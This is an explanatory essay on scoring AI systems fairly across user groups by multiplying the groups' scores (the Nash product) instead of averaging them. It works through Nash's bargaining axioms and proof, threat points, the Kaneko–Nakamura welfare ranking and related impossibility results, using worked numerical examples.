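# The Nash product instead of the average: can bargaining axioms make AI evaluation fair across groups?

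## Turning several groups' scores into one number

The Nash product is a rule for judging outcomes that affect several parties. It multiplies the parties' gains and ranks the outcome with the largest product highest. John Nash, an American mathematician, published it in 1950 as the solution to a problem about two people bargaining. He derived it from a handful of axioms, conditions that he thought any reasonable settlement should meet. Evaluators of artificial intelligence face a similar problem. A chatbot or speech recogniser serves some groups of people better than others, and someone has to decide which version to release. Most evaluators average the groups' scores, but an average can be high even when one group gets poor service. Multiplying the scores is one possible remedy.

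### Where per-group scores come from

A per-group score is the score a system gets from one group of raters or users, usually an average within that group. Speech recognition is the clearest example, because the score is a count of wrongly transcribed words. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The midpoint, 27%, matches neither group's error rate. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) recounts that the gap persisted when the team compared identical phrases. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) compared 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 and found that the difference between mainstream US English and minority accents did not reliably shrink from one generation to the next.

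Chatbot scores are often a matter of opinion. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, had language models answer survey questions and compared the answers with those they expected from each group. They gave each answer a mark between 0 and 1 and averaged the marks to get the group's score. The groups were countries in one dataset and demographic groups within a single country in another. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, who each talked to two anonymous models side by side and picked the better one. The recruits fell into 22 groups by country, age, ethnicity and politics. Their preferences differed most by age. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

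A rater population is the set of people whose ratings an evaluator pools as one group, whether by country, age, gender, language or opinion. The data don't determine how to divide raters into groups. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) grouped its raters by single traits and by combinations of traits, such as gender and generation. Narrower groups can reveal disagreements that broader ones hide, but each contains fewer raters.

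Not dividing people into groups also has a drawback, which Wu and Bodhwani (2026) illustrate in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* with two groups of equal size and a question with two answers. In one group 80% of people choose answer A, and in the other 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still predicts the overall 50–50 split perfectly.

### Why developers want one number

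An evaluator could publish a separate score for each group, which is the most common practice in speech research according to the survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026). These scores help a reader who wants to know about one group, but they don't show which of two models is better overall unless one is at least as good for every group. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups doesn't settle this either, since a model that serves every group equally badly has a gap of zero.

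Ng (2022) argues in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a handbook for engineers, that a single metric helps a team that is trying many ideas, because the team can rank all its candidates and quickly see whether the latest change helped. Ng's example is a program that recognises cats in photographs and has separate accuracies for the United States, China, India and everywhere else. Ng suggests combining them into an average, weighted or not. Artificial Analysis' *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark* likewise scores each model in each language and uses the average across all languages as its headline index.

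A combined score affects what developers work on. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) argue that a benchmark's weights determine which capabilities laboratories invest in next. They write about test questions, but the same reasoning applies to groups. Under an equal-weight average, a point gained in the best-served group raises the index as much as a point gained in the worst-served one, so a developer trying to raise the index will focus on the groups whose scores are easiest to improve.

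### Average, worst case and product

A system gets scores u_1, u_2, …, u_n from n groups. The average, which economists call the utilitarian rule, is the sum of these scores divided by n. The worst-case rule, also called maximin or egalitarian, uses only the smallest score. The Nash product is u_1 × u_2 × … × u_n. Its nth root, the geometric mean, is on the same scale as the original scores and ranks systems in the same order as the product.

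Suppose a developer has three models, X, Y and Z, and two groups, A and B, that score them between 0 and 1.

| Model | Group A | Group B | Average | Nash product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.95 | 0.45 | **0.70** | 0.428 | 0.45 |
| Y | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.69 | **0.464** | 0.58 |
| Z | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.384 | **0.62** |

The average picks X, the product picks Y and the worst-case rule picks Z. All three models are Pareto optimal, meaning that no available model is better for one group without being worse for another. If the scores are right, more testing won't settle which model to choose, because the rules disagree only about how much one group's loss should count against another's gain. Keeping the average also involves that judgement. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) point out in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that any objective built on an unweighted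 average, including accuracy, already implies a choice about how to distribute value.

Moving from X to Y lowers the average but raises the product. The average falls because group A loses 0.15 and group B gains only 0.13. The product depends on proportional changes, so it rises when A's score falls by 16% and B's rises by 29%. From Y to Z, A loses 22.5% of its score and B gains only 7%, so the product falls.

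Logarithms make this exact. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(u_1 × u_2 × … × u_n) = log u_1 + log u_2 + … + log u_n.

The logarithm is an increasing function, so the model with the largest product also has the largest sum of logs. For X, Y and Z the sums of natural logs are −0.850, −0.768 and −0.956, so Y again ranks first. Maximising the Nash product therefore still means maximising a sum, but each score first passes through a curve that flattens as the score grows. Raising group i's score u_i by a small amount d adds about d/u_i to the sum. Under model X, an extra hundredth of a point for group B adds about twice as much as it would for group A.

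### One family of rules

The three rules belong to a single family, the power means:

M_p = ((1/n) Σ u_i^p)^(1/p).

The exponent p sets how much low scores count. At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary average. As p goes to minus infinity, the smallest score dominates and M_p approaches the minimum. At p = 0 the formula would require dividing by zero, but the limit exists. For p close to 0, u^p is approximately 1 + p log u, so the mean of the powers is about 1 + p times the mean of the logs. Raising that to the power 1/p gives, in the limit, the exponential of the mean log, which is the geometric mean. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) uses the same family to measure how well a voting rule serves voters, and describes the case p = 0 as largest when the voters' benefits are both high and equal.

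For any fixed set of positive scores, M_p never falls as p rises, a standard result that *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) restates. The geometric mean therefore lies between the minimum and the average. For model Y, the minimum is 0.58, the geometric mean is 0.681 and the average is 0.69.

The product lies between the average and the minimum, but that is a weak reason to choose it, because many other rules do too. In the running example, X wins for exponents p from 1 down to about 0.73, Y wins from there down to about −9.8, and Z wins below that. The harmonic mean (p = −1) therefore picks Y, just as the product (p = 0) does. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) describes axioms that lead to the power means, in a version that lets groups carry different weights, but those axioms leave p open, so choosing p = 0 requires a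 further reason. In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) built a system for allocating scarce health resources that lets the user decide whether the sum, the product or the minimum determines the winner.

### Changing the units

The usual reason for using the product is scale invariance: changing the units in which one party's outcomes are measured does not change the result. If group B marks out of 10 while group A still marks out of 1, all of B's scores are multiplied by 10. Model X then has scores of 0.95 and 4.5, Y has 0.80 and 5.8, and Z has 0.62 and 6.2. The averages become 2.73, 3.30 and 3.41, so the model with the highest average is now Z instead of X. The worst-case rule switches from Z to X, which it previously ranked last, because group A's score is now the lower one for every model. The products are 4.28, 4.64 and 3.84, ten times what they were, so their order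 has not changed. In the log form, the factor of 10 adds the same constant to every model's total.

Among the power means, only the geometric mean has this property. Engineers who compare computer chips value the geometric mean for the same reason. They often divide each result by that of a baseline machine, and *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) warns that the choice of baseline can reverse a ranking under the arithmetic mean but not the geometric mean.

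Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026) conclude in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* that where neither units nor zeros are comparable between people, the appropriate rule is a Nash product of gains over a baseline, possibly with unequal weights. In game theory a player's payoffs have no natural unit or zero, so tripling one player's numbers doesn't change how the game will go. In their two-player example, this tripling shifts a standard measure of inefficiency from 3/2 to 13/8 if the measure adds payoffs, but leaves it at 9/4 if the measure multiplies them.

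How much this helps an evaluator depends on the scores. A factor of ten is an artificial example, but different populations can use the same rating scale differently, and then nobody knows how one group's 0.6 compares with another's. Word error rates, by contrast, are in comparable units if a wrong word harms every speaker about equally, and a rule that ignores those units then discards information.

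### What each rule has in its favour

The average is simple and counts every improvement. With weights that follow the size of the groups, it is the score that a randomly chosen user can expect. But those weights can also leave a small group with little influence. If A supplies 90% of the users, X averages 0.90, Y 0.78 and Z 0.62, and group B's scores barely affect the results. The same thing happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. Developers usually pool the judgements into one model of what people prefer, so each group's influence grows with its share of the data, as *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues.

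The worst-case rule protects the neglected group most strongly, because gains for other groups can't make up for its loss. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that a training method based on this rule has become the default way to pursue fairness between groups with different preferences. The rule's weakness is that it ignores every score except the lowest. If a fourth model scored 0.99 for group A and 0.61 for group B, the rule would still choose Z, even though switching to the fourth model would raise group A's score by 0.37 and lower group B's by only 0.01.

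The product gives weight to weak scores without ignoring the strong ones. *VAHBench* (2026), a test of systems that generate long videos, compares the scores (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) with (1, 0.75, 0.05). Both average 0.6, but their geometric means are 0.600 and 0.335. In 2010, the United Nations similarly replaced the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean in its Human Development Index, which combines longevity, education and income. According to *Augmented Human Development*, the aim was to penalise low and uneven achievements. These precedents are a little misleading, because they combine several qualities of one video or one country. Combining the interests of separate groups of people is harder to justify, because the losers and the winners are different people.

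The product is also very sensitive to scores near zero. If one group scores zero, the product is zero however well the system serves everyone else, so *VAHBench* has to impose a small positive floor. Doubling one group's score from 0.01 to 0.02 also counts as much as doubling another's from 0.4 to 0.8.

### From bargainers to raters

Nash had a different reason for multiplying. He multiplied the parties' gains over a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if no agreement is reached. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) gives the two-party version as (V_1 − d_1) × (V_2 − d_2), where V is what a party gets from the deal and d is what it gets without one. Two bargainers know their d because each keeps what they came with if the deal fails. A group of raters has no obvious disagreement point, and an evaluator who multiplies raw scores implicitly sets it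 at the bottom of the rating scale.

The choice of starting point matters because changing it can change the ranking by product, even though changing the units can't. Measuring gains from 0.40 instead of 0 for both groups makes the products 0.028 for X, 0.072 for Y and 0.048 for Z, which moves Z above X. Measuring from 0.57 also puts Z above Y, by 0.0025 to 0.0023, and rules out X because its score for group B is below the starting point.

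Nash's axioms justify the product for people who bargain. It is unclear whether they also justify it for groups of raters, who have never met or agreed to anything and have no deal to reject.

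## Nash's two bargainers (1950)

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how much two people should each expect to gain when they can cooperate in several ways and have to agree on one. An employer and a trade union are in this position, and so are two countries negotiating a trade deal. Neither side has a reason to accept an agreement if another would be better for both, but that usually leaves many agreements, some better for one side and some for the other. Nash wanted a rule that picked just one, and he proved that only one rule meets all his conditions, without modeling the offers and counter-offers.

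### How Nash measured gains

Utility is a number for how much a person wants an outcome. Nash took his version from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who derived a person's utilities from choices between gambles. Suppose Bill would be equally happy with a book or a coin toss that wins him a box on heads and nothing on tails. If getting nothing has utility 0 and the box has utility 4, the book has utility 2. The utility of a gamble is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

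The zero and unit of Bill's utility scale are arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit. If u describes Bill's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. Nash set each person's zero at the disagreement point, the outcome without cooperation, so each utility became a gain over that outcome. Each person's unit remained arbitrary and could be chosen independently of the other's.

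For this reason, scale invariance isn't among Nash's numbered conditions. If multiplying Bill's utilities by ten changes nothing about Bill, it can't change the deal he should make. Later writers usually list scale invariance as a fourth axiom. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* explain, it covers only changes to the unit and zero point, because only those leave this kind of utility equivalent. The argument relies on utilities that come from choices between gambles. A group's average rating on a five-point scale doesn't, so an evaluator would have to defend scale invariance on other grounds.

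Each deal gives a pair of utilities, which is a point on a graph with one person's utility on each axis. The feasible set S contains every point that some deal can produce. Nash assumed that S is compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its edge, so the product reaches a maximum somewhere in S. He also assumed that S is convex, which means the straight line between any two of its points lies inside it.

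Lotteries make the set convex. An early edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* gives the example of two soldiers who would each like to flee while the other stays to fight. The one who flees gets 3 and the one who stays gets 0. They could agree to roll two dice, so that the first soldier flees if the total is six or less and the second flees otherwise. The first soldier then flees with probability 5/12, and their expected utilities are 1.25 and 1.75, a point on the line between (3, 0) and (0, 3).

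### Three conditions

The first five of Nash's numbered assumptions concern one person's preferences and produce the utilities just described. The other three concern the deal the two people reach, which he wrote as c(S).

- Condition 6 is Pareto optimality, in a slightly weak form. The two people never choose a point of S if another point of S is better for both of them.
- Condition 7 is independence of irrelevant alternatives. If a larger set T contains S, and the deal for T is available in S, then the deal for S is the same: c(S) = c(T).
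- Condition 8 is symmetry. If S contains (b, a) whenever it contains (a, b), both people get the same utility.

Pareto optimality reflects each person's wish to gain as much as possible. Nash said that symmetry expresses equal bargaining skill. If the utilities don't distinguish the two people, only a difference in skill could lead to an unequal deal.

Condition 7 needs more defence. Nash argued that if two people consider c(T) a fair bargain when all of T is available, and c(T) is in S, they should be willing to promise each other not to seek anything outside S. That promise reduces their problem to S and leaves the deal unchanged. Mariotti, in *Fair Bargains*, accepts that a condition like this may be a test of whether one person chooses rationally, but finds it hard to see why it should bind a fair arbitrator. An arbitrator might think the options a person loses are relevant even if nobody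 would have chosen them.

### The proof

Among the deals from which both people gain, let P be the one with the largest product u_1 × u_2. Convexity ensures that there is only one such deal. If two different points tied for the largest product, the point halfway between them would also be available and would have a larger product. For example, (1, 4) and (4, 1) both have a product of 4, but their midpoint, (2.5, 2.5), has a product of 6.25.

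Since the units are arbitrary, we can divide each person's utilities by that person's utility at P. P becomes (1, 1), and the largest product in S is now 1.

The next step is to show that no point of S has u_1 + u_2 greater than 2. Suppose one did, and write it as (1 + a, 1 + b), where a + b is positive. By convexity, S also contains every point on the line from (1, 1) to it, which means all the points (1 + ta, 1 + tb) with t between 0 and 1. Their product is

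(1 + ta)(1 + tb) = 1 + t(a + b) + t²ab.

When t is very small, the last term is negligible next to t(a + b), so the product is above 1. But 1 is the largest product in S, so no such point exists.

All of S therefore lies on or below the line u_1 + u_2 = 2. Because S is bounded, Nash could draw a square T around it that has one side on that line and is symmetric about the diagonal u_1 = u_2. If T were the feasible set, symmetry would put the deal on the diagonal, and Pareto optimality would rule out every point there except (1, 1), where the diagonal meets the line. So c(T) = (1, 1). This point is also in S, so condition 7 gives c(S) = (1, 1). In the original units, this point is P.

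Condition 7 comes in only at the last step, where T has a straight edge that just touches S. Trockel (2005), in *In What Sense Is the Nash Solution Fair?*, points out that a weaker condition, limited to larger sets with such an edge, is enough to single out the Nash product. Trockel also recalls a 1969 result by Lloyd Shapley. After the rescaling, (1, 1) has the largest sum in S and gives both people the same amount. Those two aims usually conflict, but the Nash solution is the deal that meets both once the units are suitably chosen.

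### Bill and Jack's trade

In Nash's main example, Bill and Jack have nine objects between them and no money. The utility of several objects is the sum of their separate utilities.

| Object | Owner | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
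| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

Each object can stay or change hands, which makes 512 possible trades. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat, and Jack gives Bill the pen, toy and knife. Bill receives goods he values at 20 and gives up goods he values at 8, a gain of 12. Jack receives goods he values at 9 and gives up goods he values at 4, a gain of 5. Maximizing the sum of the gains and maximizing the smaller gain lead to different deals.

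| Rule | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 14 | 4 | **18** | 56 |
| Nash product | 12 | 5 | 17 | **60** |
| Worst-case rule, with lotteries | 6.75 | 6.75 | 13.5 | 45.6 |

The sum is largest when each object goes to whoever values it more. The whip, bat and hat are worth the same to both, so moving them doesn't affect the sum, and several trades tie at 18. The table shows the tied trade that is best for Jack. Another gives Bill a gain of 18 and Jack no gain.

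If Bill also hands over the ball, the gains change from (14, 4) to (12, 5), which is Nash's trade. Bill's gain falls by 14% and Jack's rises by 25%, so the product rises from 56 to 60. If Jack then keeps the knife, the gains become (6, 7). A lottery with a 7/8 chance of (6, 7) and a 1/8 chance of (12, 5) gives each of them an expected gain of 6.75. Without lotteries, the person who gains less can't get more than 6.

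Gains of 6.75 each are equal only if one unit of Bill's utility matches one unit of Jack's, and Nash called the utility functions in the table arbitrary. As with models X, Y and Z, changing the units can change the result under the sum and the worst-case rule, but not under the product. For example, if Jack's numbers were two and a half times as large, Nash's trade would have the largest sum instead of (14, 4).

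Money would remove most of the conflict between the rules. Suppose Bill and Jack could pay each other and a unit of utility were worth a dollar to both. They could make the (14, 4) trade and Bill could then pay Jack $5, leaving each of them 9 better off. This deal has the largest sum, the largest product and the largest minimum. Nash also found that when money serves as the measure of utility for both bargainers, they make the same profit. Groups of users can't transfer speech-recognition accuracy to one another, so an evaluator can't resolve the conflict this way.

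The example also shows what condition 7 implies. Before any restriction, Jack gains 5, while the most he could get by lottery without making Bill worse off is 8.5. Suppose someone forbids every deal that gives Jack more than 5. Nash's trade is still allowed, so it remains the solution, even though Jack now gets the most he can and Bill gets 12 out of a possible 18. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule in 1975 that does respond to such changes.

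### Choosing without lotteries

Lotteries are essential when the good cannot be divided. If Bill and Jack must decide which of them gets a single object, every outcome without a lottery has a product of zero, because one of them gains nothing. A coin toss gives each of them half the object's utility in expectation, and Nash accepted that a fair bargain might take this form.

An evaluator choosing one model from a list has only a few separate points, which don't form a convex set, so Nash's conditions can conflict. If the only deals are (1, 4) and (4, 1), symmetry requires equal gains, but the only equal outcome is no deal, which Pareto optimality rules out.

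Mariotti describes two ways to deal with this. One is to let the rule return tied deals, here (1, 4) and (4, 1). On finite lists, only the Nash product satisfies versions of Nash's conditions that allow ties. The other is to require a single answer and give up scale invariance. If people can always discard part of their gains, and the feasible set need not be convex, then Pareto optimality, symmetry and independence of irrelevant alternatives together require equal gains. Mariotti credits this result to Joseph Greenberg. The worst-case rule also gives equal gains in that setting, so Nash's numbered conditions can support either rule, depending on how one treats lotteries and ties.

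### What Nash assumed about the parties

Nash idealised his bargainers as highly rational, able to compare their own desires accurately, equally skilled at bargaining, and fully informed of each other's preferences. Either can refuse a deal. In the 1950 setting, neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so if one refuses, they lose only the gains from the deal.

The conditions also ignore how the negotiation proceeds, as the early *Game Theory and Ethics* entry points out. In its example, each soldier gets 2 if both stay and 1 if both flee, and the Nash solution gives them 2 each. But if only one soldier can make an offer, and the other can only accept or refuse, the first can propose a lottery that gives him almost 2.5 and the other just over 1. The other does better by accepting than by refusing, so the first gains an advantage that symmetry excludes by assumption.

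### Threats

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to people who can harm each other. Each person first chooses what to do if the talks fail. Those choices determine the disagreement point, and the two then bargain over the gains beyond that point. A threat can therefore improve a person's outcome even if nobody carries it out.

Suppose A and B can share 10 units, and both get nothing if they disagree. The Nash product is largest when they get 5 each. Now suppose A threatens that, if they disagree, it will take an action that makes A lose 1 unit and B lose 6. If A's share is x, the product becomes (x + 1)(16 − x), which is largest at x = 7.5. Because the threat would hurt B more than A, B's share falls from 5 to 2.5, although the amount to be shared is the same.

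Nash also wanted to show that self-interested people would reach this solution without an arbitrator. The 1950 version of *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, issued by the RAND Corporation, announces two derivations, one from axioms and one from a model of negotiation. In the model, each person demands an amount of utility. If the demands are compatible, both people get what they asked for, and otherwise they get the disagreement point. As Trockel explains, this game has infinitely many equilibria, which are pairs of demands where neither person would gain by changing only their own. Nash therefore studied smoothed versions of the game, in which the players are slightly uncertain whether demands near the limit are compatible.

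This uncertainty explains where the product comes from. Let h be the probability that demands u_1 and u_2 are compatible, with the disagreement point at zero. The first person wants to maximise u_1 × h. With u_2 fixed, this is the same as maximising u_1 × u_2 × h, and the same reasoning applies to the second person. The demands that maximise u_1 × u_2 × h are therefore an equilibrium, and they approach the Nash solution as the uncertainty disappears.

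### Strength and fairness

If threats affect the disagreement point, the product rewards people who can make them. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite gave an early example in a 1954 lecture about two men, Luke and Matthew, who compete for a limited resource. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives the utilities. If Luke has the whole resource, he gets 1 and Matthew gets 2/9. If Matthew has it, Luke gets 1/2 and Matthew gets 1. If both insist on having it, Luke gets 0 and Matthew gets 1/9. This conflict is the worst outcome for Luke but not for Matthew, so Matthew can threaten it to press for a better deal.

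With conflict as the disagreement point and x as Luke's share, the Nash product is proportional to (1 + x)(8 − 7x). It is largest at x = 1/14, so Luke gets 7% of the resource and Matthew gets 93%. If both men instead held back after a failed negotiation, which would give Luke 1/6 and Matthew 0, Luke's share would be 13/42, or 31%, even though the resource and the men's preferences are the same.

The political philosopher John Rawls argued that a fair agreement has to eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up over a society's history, in a passage of *Justice as Fairness* that Otsuka (2025) reproduces in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*. Rawls rejected distribution to persons "according to their threat advantage" as a basis for political justice. The game theorist Ken Binmore, whom Mariotti quotes, thought that reading Nash's axioms as criteria for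 fair arbitration misunderstood Nash's motives.

Mariotti agrees with Binmore about the axioms but argues that the solution can still be fair. In this argument, an arbitrator doesn't know how Bill's units compare with Jack's but accepts a mild principle of justice named after Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen. The principle condemns a deal if another available deal would leave the better-off person with more and the worse-off person with more, even if Bill and Jack swap those positions. If the arbitrator chooses (14, 4) and one unit of Bill's utility later turns out to equal 0.35 of Jack's, the chosen deal was worth (4.9, 4) in comparable units, and Nash's trade would have been worth (4.2, 5). The principle then condemns the arbitrator's choice, because Nash's trade would have given the better-off person 5 instead of 4.9 and the worse-off person 4.2 instead of 4.

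Mariotti proves that the Nash product is the only scale-invariant rule that never has this problem. The proof that it avoids the problem is short. Swapping two people's gains leaves the product unchanged, so any deal that beat the Nash solution in this way would have a larger product, but the Nash solution already has the largest product possible.

This is a good argument for an evaluator who suspects that groups use a rating scale differently. It doesn't answer Rawls, because Mariotti measures gains from a disagreement point and takes that point as given. Mariotti says the result applies only where such a point may properly affect the distribution. Trockel defends the Nash solution differently, arguing that it matches the outcome of an artificial competitive market and so protects each person from exploitation by the other. But competition doesn't correct unequal starting positions either.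 Someone who agrees with Rawls can still multiply gains, but must choose the disagreement point on moral grounds, which Nash's axioms don't supply.

### More than two parties

For n parties the Nash solution maximises

(u_1 − d_1) × (u_2 − d_2) × … × (u_n − d_n),

where d_i is party i's disagreement point. The proof works as before. One rescales the best point to (1, 1, …, 1), shows that no point has a sum greater than n, and encloses the feasible set in a symmetric one.

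Rasmusen (2020) observes in *Back to Bargaining Basics* that Nash's axioms carry over to n players, but that no non-cooperative model of how n people negotiate has become standard. One complication is that two of three parties may be able to make a deal without the third, whereas in the Nash product the only alternative to a deal among all three is no deal.

With several parties, another property can replace condition 7. Suppose some parties have received their gains and the rest apply the Nash product again to what remains. Nobody's gain changes, because the settled gains are constant factors and the original solution maximised the product of the remaining gains. The 2021 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reapplication stability. Terje Lensberg proved in 1988 that this property, combined with Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, leads to the Nash product.

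Symmetry among n parties also assumes that the parties are known. Bill and Jack are clearly two people, but an evaluator decides how to divide raters into groups. In the earlier example with models X, Y and Z, Y had the highest product. If the evaluator splits group A into two groups that both give A's scores, the products become 0.406 for X, 0.371 for Y and 0.238 for Z, so X now has the highest product.

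## Ranking outcomes for a whole society (Kaneko and Nakamura, 1979)

Nash's rule picks one point from a convex set, but an evaluator has a finite list of models and often wants all of them in order, since the best one may be too expensive for some buyers. The evaluator therefore needs a welfare ranking, a rule that orders all outcomes from worst to best for the whole society. In 1979 Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura published axioms that only the Nash product ranking satisfies.

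### From choosing to ranking

Two models on a finite list can tie for the largest product, so the rule has to return a set of winners. The economist Kenneth Arrow introduced a version of independence that fits this case in 1959, and *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions* (Kensei Nakamura, 2025) gives it. It requires that if someone shortens the list and at least one winner remains, the winners of the shorter list are exactly the old winners still on it.

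A rule that meets this condition on every finite list ranks the outcomes. We say x is at least as good as y if x wins, alone or in a tie, when the list contains only x and y. Suppose x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z. On the list of all three, if z wins then y must win too, and if y wins then x must win too, so x wins in every case. It still wins when y is removed, so x is at least as good as z.

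The rule that Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed can rank the same models differently when another model is added to the list. It divides each model's score with a group by the best score any model on the list gets with that group, then picks the model whose smaller ratio is largest. For models X, Y and Z from the earlier example, the smaller ratios are 0.73, 0.84 and 0.65, so Y wins. Adding a model that nobody would release, which scores 0.10 with group A and 1.00 with group B, changes those ratios to 0.45, 0.58 and 0.62, so Z wins.

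This sensitivity can be reasonable in a negotiation, since removing options can change the balance of bargaining power. But Nakamura argues that this objection to Nash's independence condition no longer applies if a welfare function already exists, and that scale invariance then becomes the more doubtful axiom.

In work on welfare rankings, "independence of irrelevant alternatives" has a second meaning. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, define it for pairs: if everyone's utilities for x and y are the same in two situations, x and y must rank the same way in both. They also require the rule to work for any utilities and to rank two outcomes equally if each person gets the same utility from both. With at least three alternatives, these three conditions imply a single ordering of lists of utilities. For an evaluator, this means that only the groups'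 scores for two models can affect how those models compare. It rules out standardising each group's scores against the other models on the current list.

### The Nash social welfare function

Kaneko and Nakamura's *The Nash Social Welfare Function* starts from people's preferences over social states and lotteries between them. It also assumes a reference state x0, which everyone considers worse than any state in the ranking. Kaneko and Nakamura had in mind one of the worst states imaginable. They imposed four conditions.

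- Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, x ranks above y.
- Independence: the ranking of x and y depends only on how each person compares x, y and x0, including lotteries among them. The names of the states don't matter.
- Anonymity: exchanging two people's preferences doesn't change the ranking.
- Continuity: a small enough change in utilities doesn't reverse a strict ranking.

The only ranking that meets all four orders states by

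W(x) = Σ log(u_i(x) − u_i(x0)).

This is the log of the Nash product, with x0 in place of the disagreement point, so the ranking doesn't depend on the zero or unit of anyone's utility scale.

Computing the ranking requires only each person's preferences over lotteries, not a comparison of one person's gains with another's. Suppose Ann prefers x to y, and considers y exactly as good as an 80% chance of x with a 20% chance of x0. Her gain from y is then 0.8 times her gain from x. Ben prefers y, and considers x as good as a 60% chance of y with a 40% chance of x0, so his gain from x is 0.6 times his gain from y. The product of their gains from x divided by the product of their gains from y is (1/0.8) × 0.6 = 0.75, so y ranks higher.

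Raters don't answer questions about gambles with a terrible outcome, so an evaluator has to place x0 on the rating scale some other way. Raising it from 0 to 0.40 moved Z above X in the earlier example. Lowering it matters too. If x0 is a distance c below zero for both groups, the product is

(u_A + c)(u_B + c) = u_A u_B + c(u_A + u_B) + c².

When c is large, the middle term, which contains the sum of the scores, determines the ranking. For c = 10, the products are 114.43 for X, 114.26 for Y and 112.78 for Z, the same order as the average gives. X overtakes Y once c exceeds about 1.8. A reference state as bad as the one Kaneko and Nakamura imagined can therefore make the product rank outcomes almost as an average would.

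The distance can also differ between the groups. If x0 is 100 below zero for group A and 10 below for group B, an extra point for B counts almost ten times as much as one for A, so the group that would lose less by falling to x0 has more influence.

### Why separate rescaling leaves only the product

Rescaling everyone's scores together is a much weaker test of a ranking than rescaling each group's separately. In *Cardinal Welfarism*, Moulin starts with a continuous, symmetric ranking in which raising one party's utility always improves the result, and which ignores any party who gets the same utility from both options. Such a ranking must add up some increasing function of each party's utility. If multiplying all utilities by the same factor never changes the ranking, that function must be a power or a logarithm. Moulin then requires that a transfer from a better-off party to a worse-off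 one never lowers welfare if it narrows the gap between them, which leaves the power means with exponents of 1 or less. These include both the average and the product, so checking that a ranking stays the same when every group's scores are converted to percentages can't help us choose between them.

Now suppose the ranking must also stay the same when we multiply each group's scores by a different positive factor. All scores are positive, and their zeros are fixed. Compare model Y, which scores (0.80, 0.58), with model F, which scores 0.681 for both groups, the geometric mean of Y's scores.

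Suppose Y ranks above F. By symmetry, a model Y′ with scores (0.58, 0.80) also ranks above F. Multiplying group A's scores by 0.58/0.681 and group B's by 0.80/0.681 turns Y into F and F into Y′, so F must rank above Y′, a contradiction. Supposing F ranks above Y also leads to a contradiction, so Y and F tie.

By the same argument, any model with two positive scores ties with a model whose score for both groups is the geometric mean of those two scores. The Pareto condition ranks models that score the same for both groups by that shared score, so the ranking must be by geometric mean.

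Logarithms extend the proof to n groups. Multiplying a group's scores by a constant adds a constant to their logs, so the ranking of two lists can depend only on the differences between their logs. For any list of logs a, let m be the list in which every entry is the mean of a. If a ranked above m, so would all n rotations of a, and each rotation minus m would rank above the zero list. Because shifts don't affect the ranking, the sum of those n differences would also rank above the zero list. But the sum is zero, so a and m must tie.

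Symmetry makes the weights equal. With continuity but not symmetry, models are ranked by Σ w_i log u_i, and the weights can be unequal. If neither condition is required, one could rank models by group A's score and use group B's only to break ties. That ranking also stays the same however each group's scores are rescaled.

### When the zeros are arbitrary too

The proof fails if each group's zero can also move. An evaluator can then add a different constant to each group's scores as well as multiply them, and no reference state moves with the scores.

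In the earlier example, group A gives X 0.95 and Y 0.80, and group B gives X 0.45 and Y 0.58. Changing A's unit and zero can turn its two scores into any two numbers in the same order, and likewise for B, so the sizes of the differences can't be used. Only the order can be used, and it shows that A prefers X and B prefers Y, so every disagreement between the groups must have the same result.

That result can't be a tie. If X tied with Y, then a third model Z with scores (0.96, 0.46) would also have to tie with Y, because group A still prefers Z to Y and group B still prefers Y to Z. But Z is better than X for both groups, so it must rank above X and therefore above Y, which contradicts the tie. Therefore one group's preference prevails in every disagreement.

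The economist Amartya Sen proved the general result in 1970. As Blackorby and Bossert explain, Arrow had already shown that no satisfactory welfare ranking exists if we know only the order of each person's preferences. Sen showed that knowing the size of each person's gains doesn't help if nobody can compare those gains between people. One person still decides the ranking of any two outcomes whenever that person strictly prefers one to the other.

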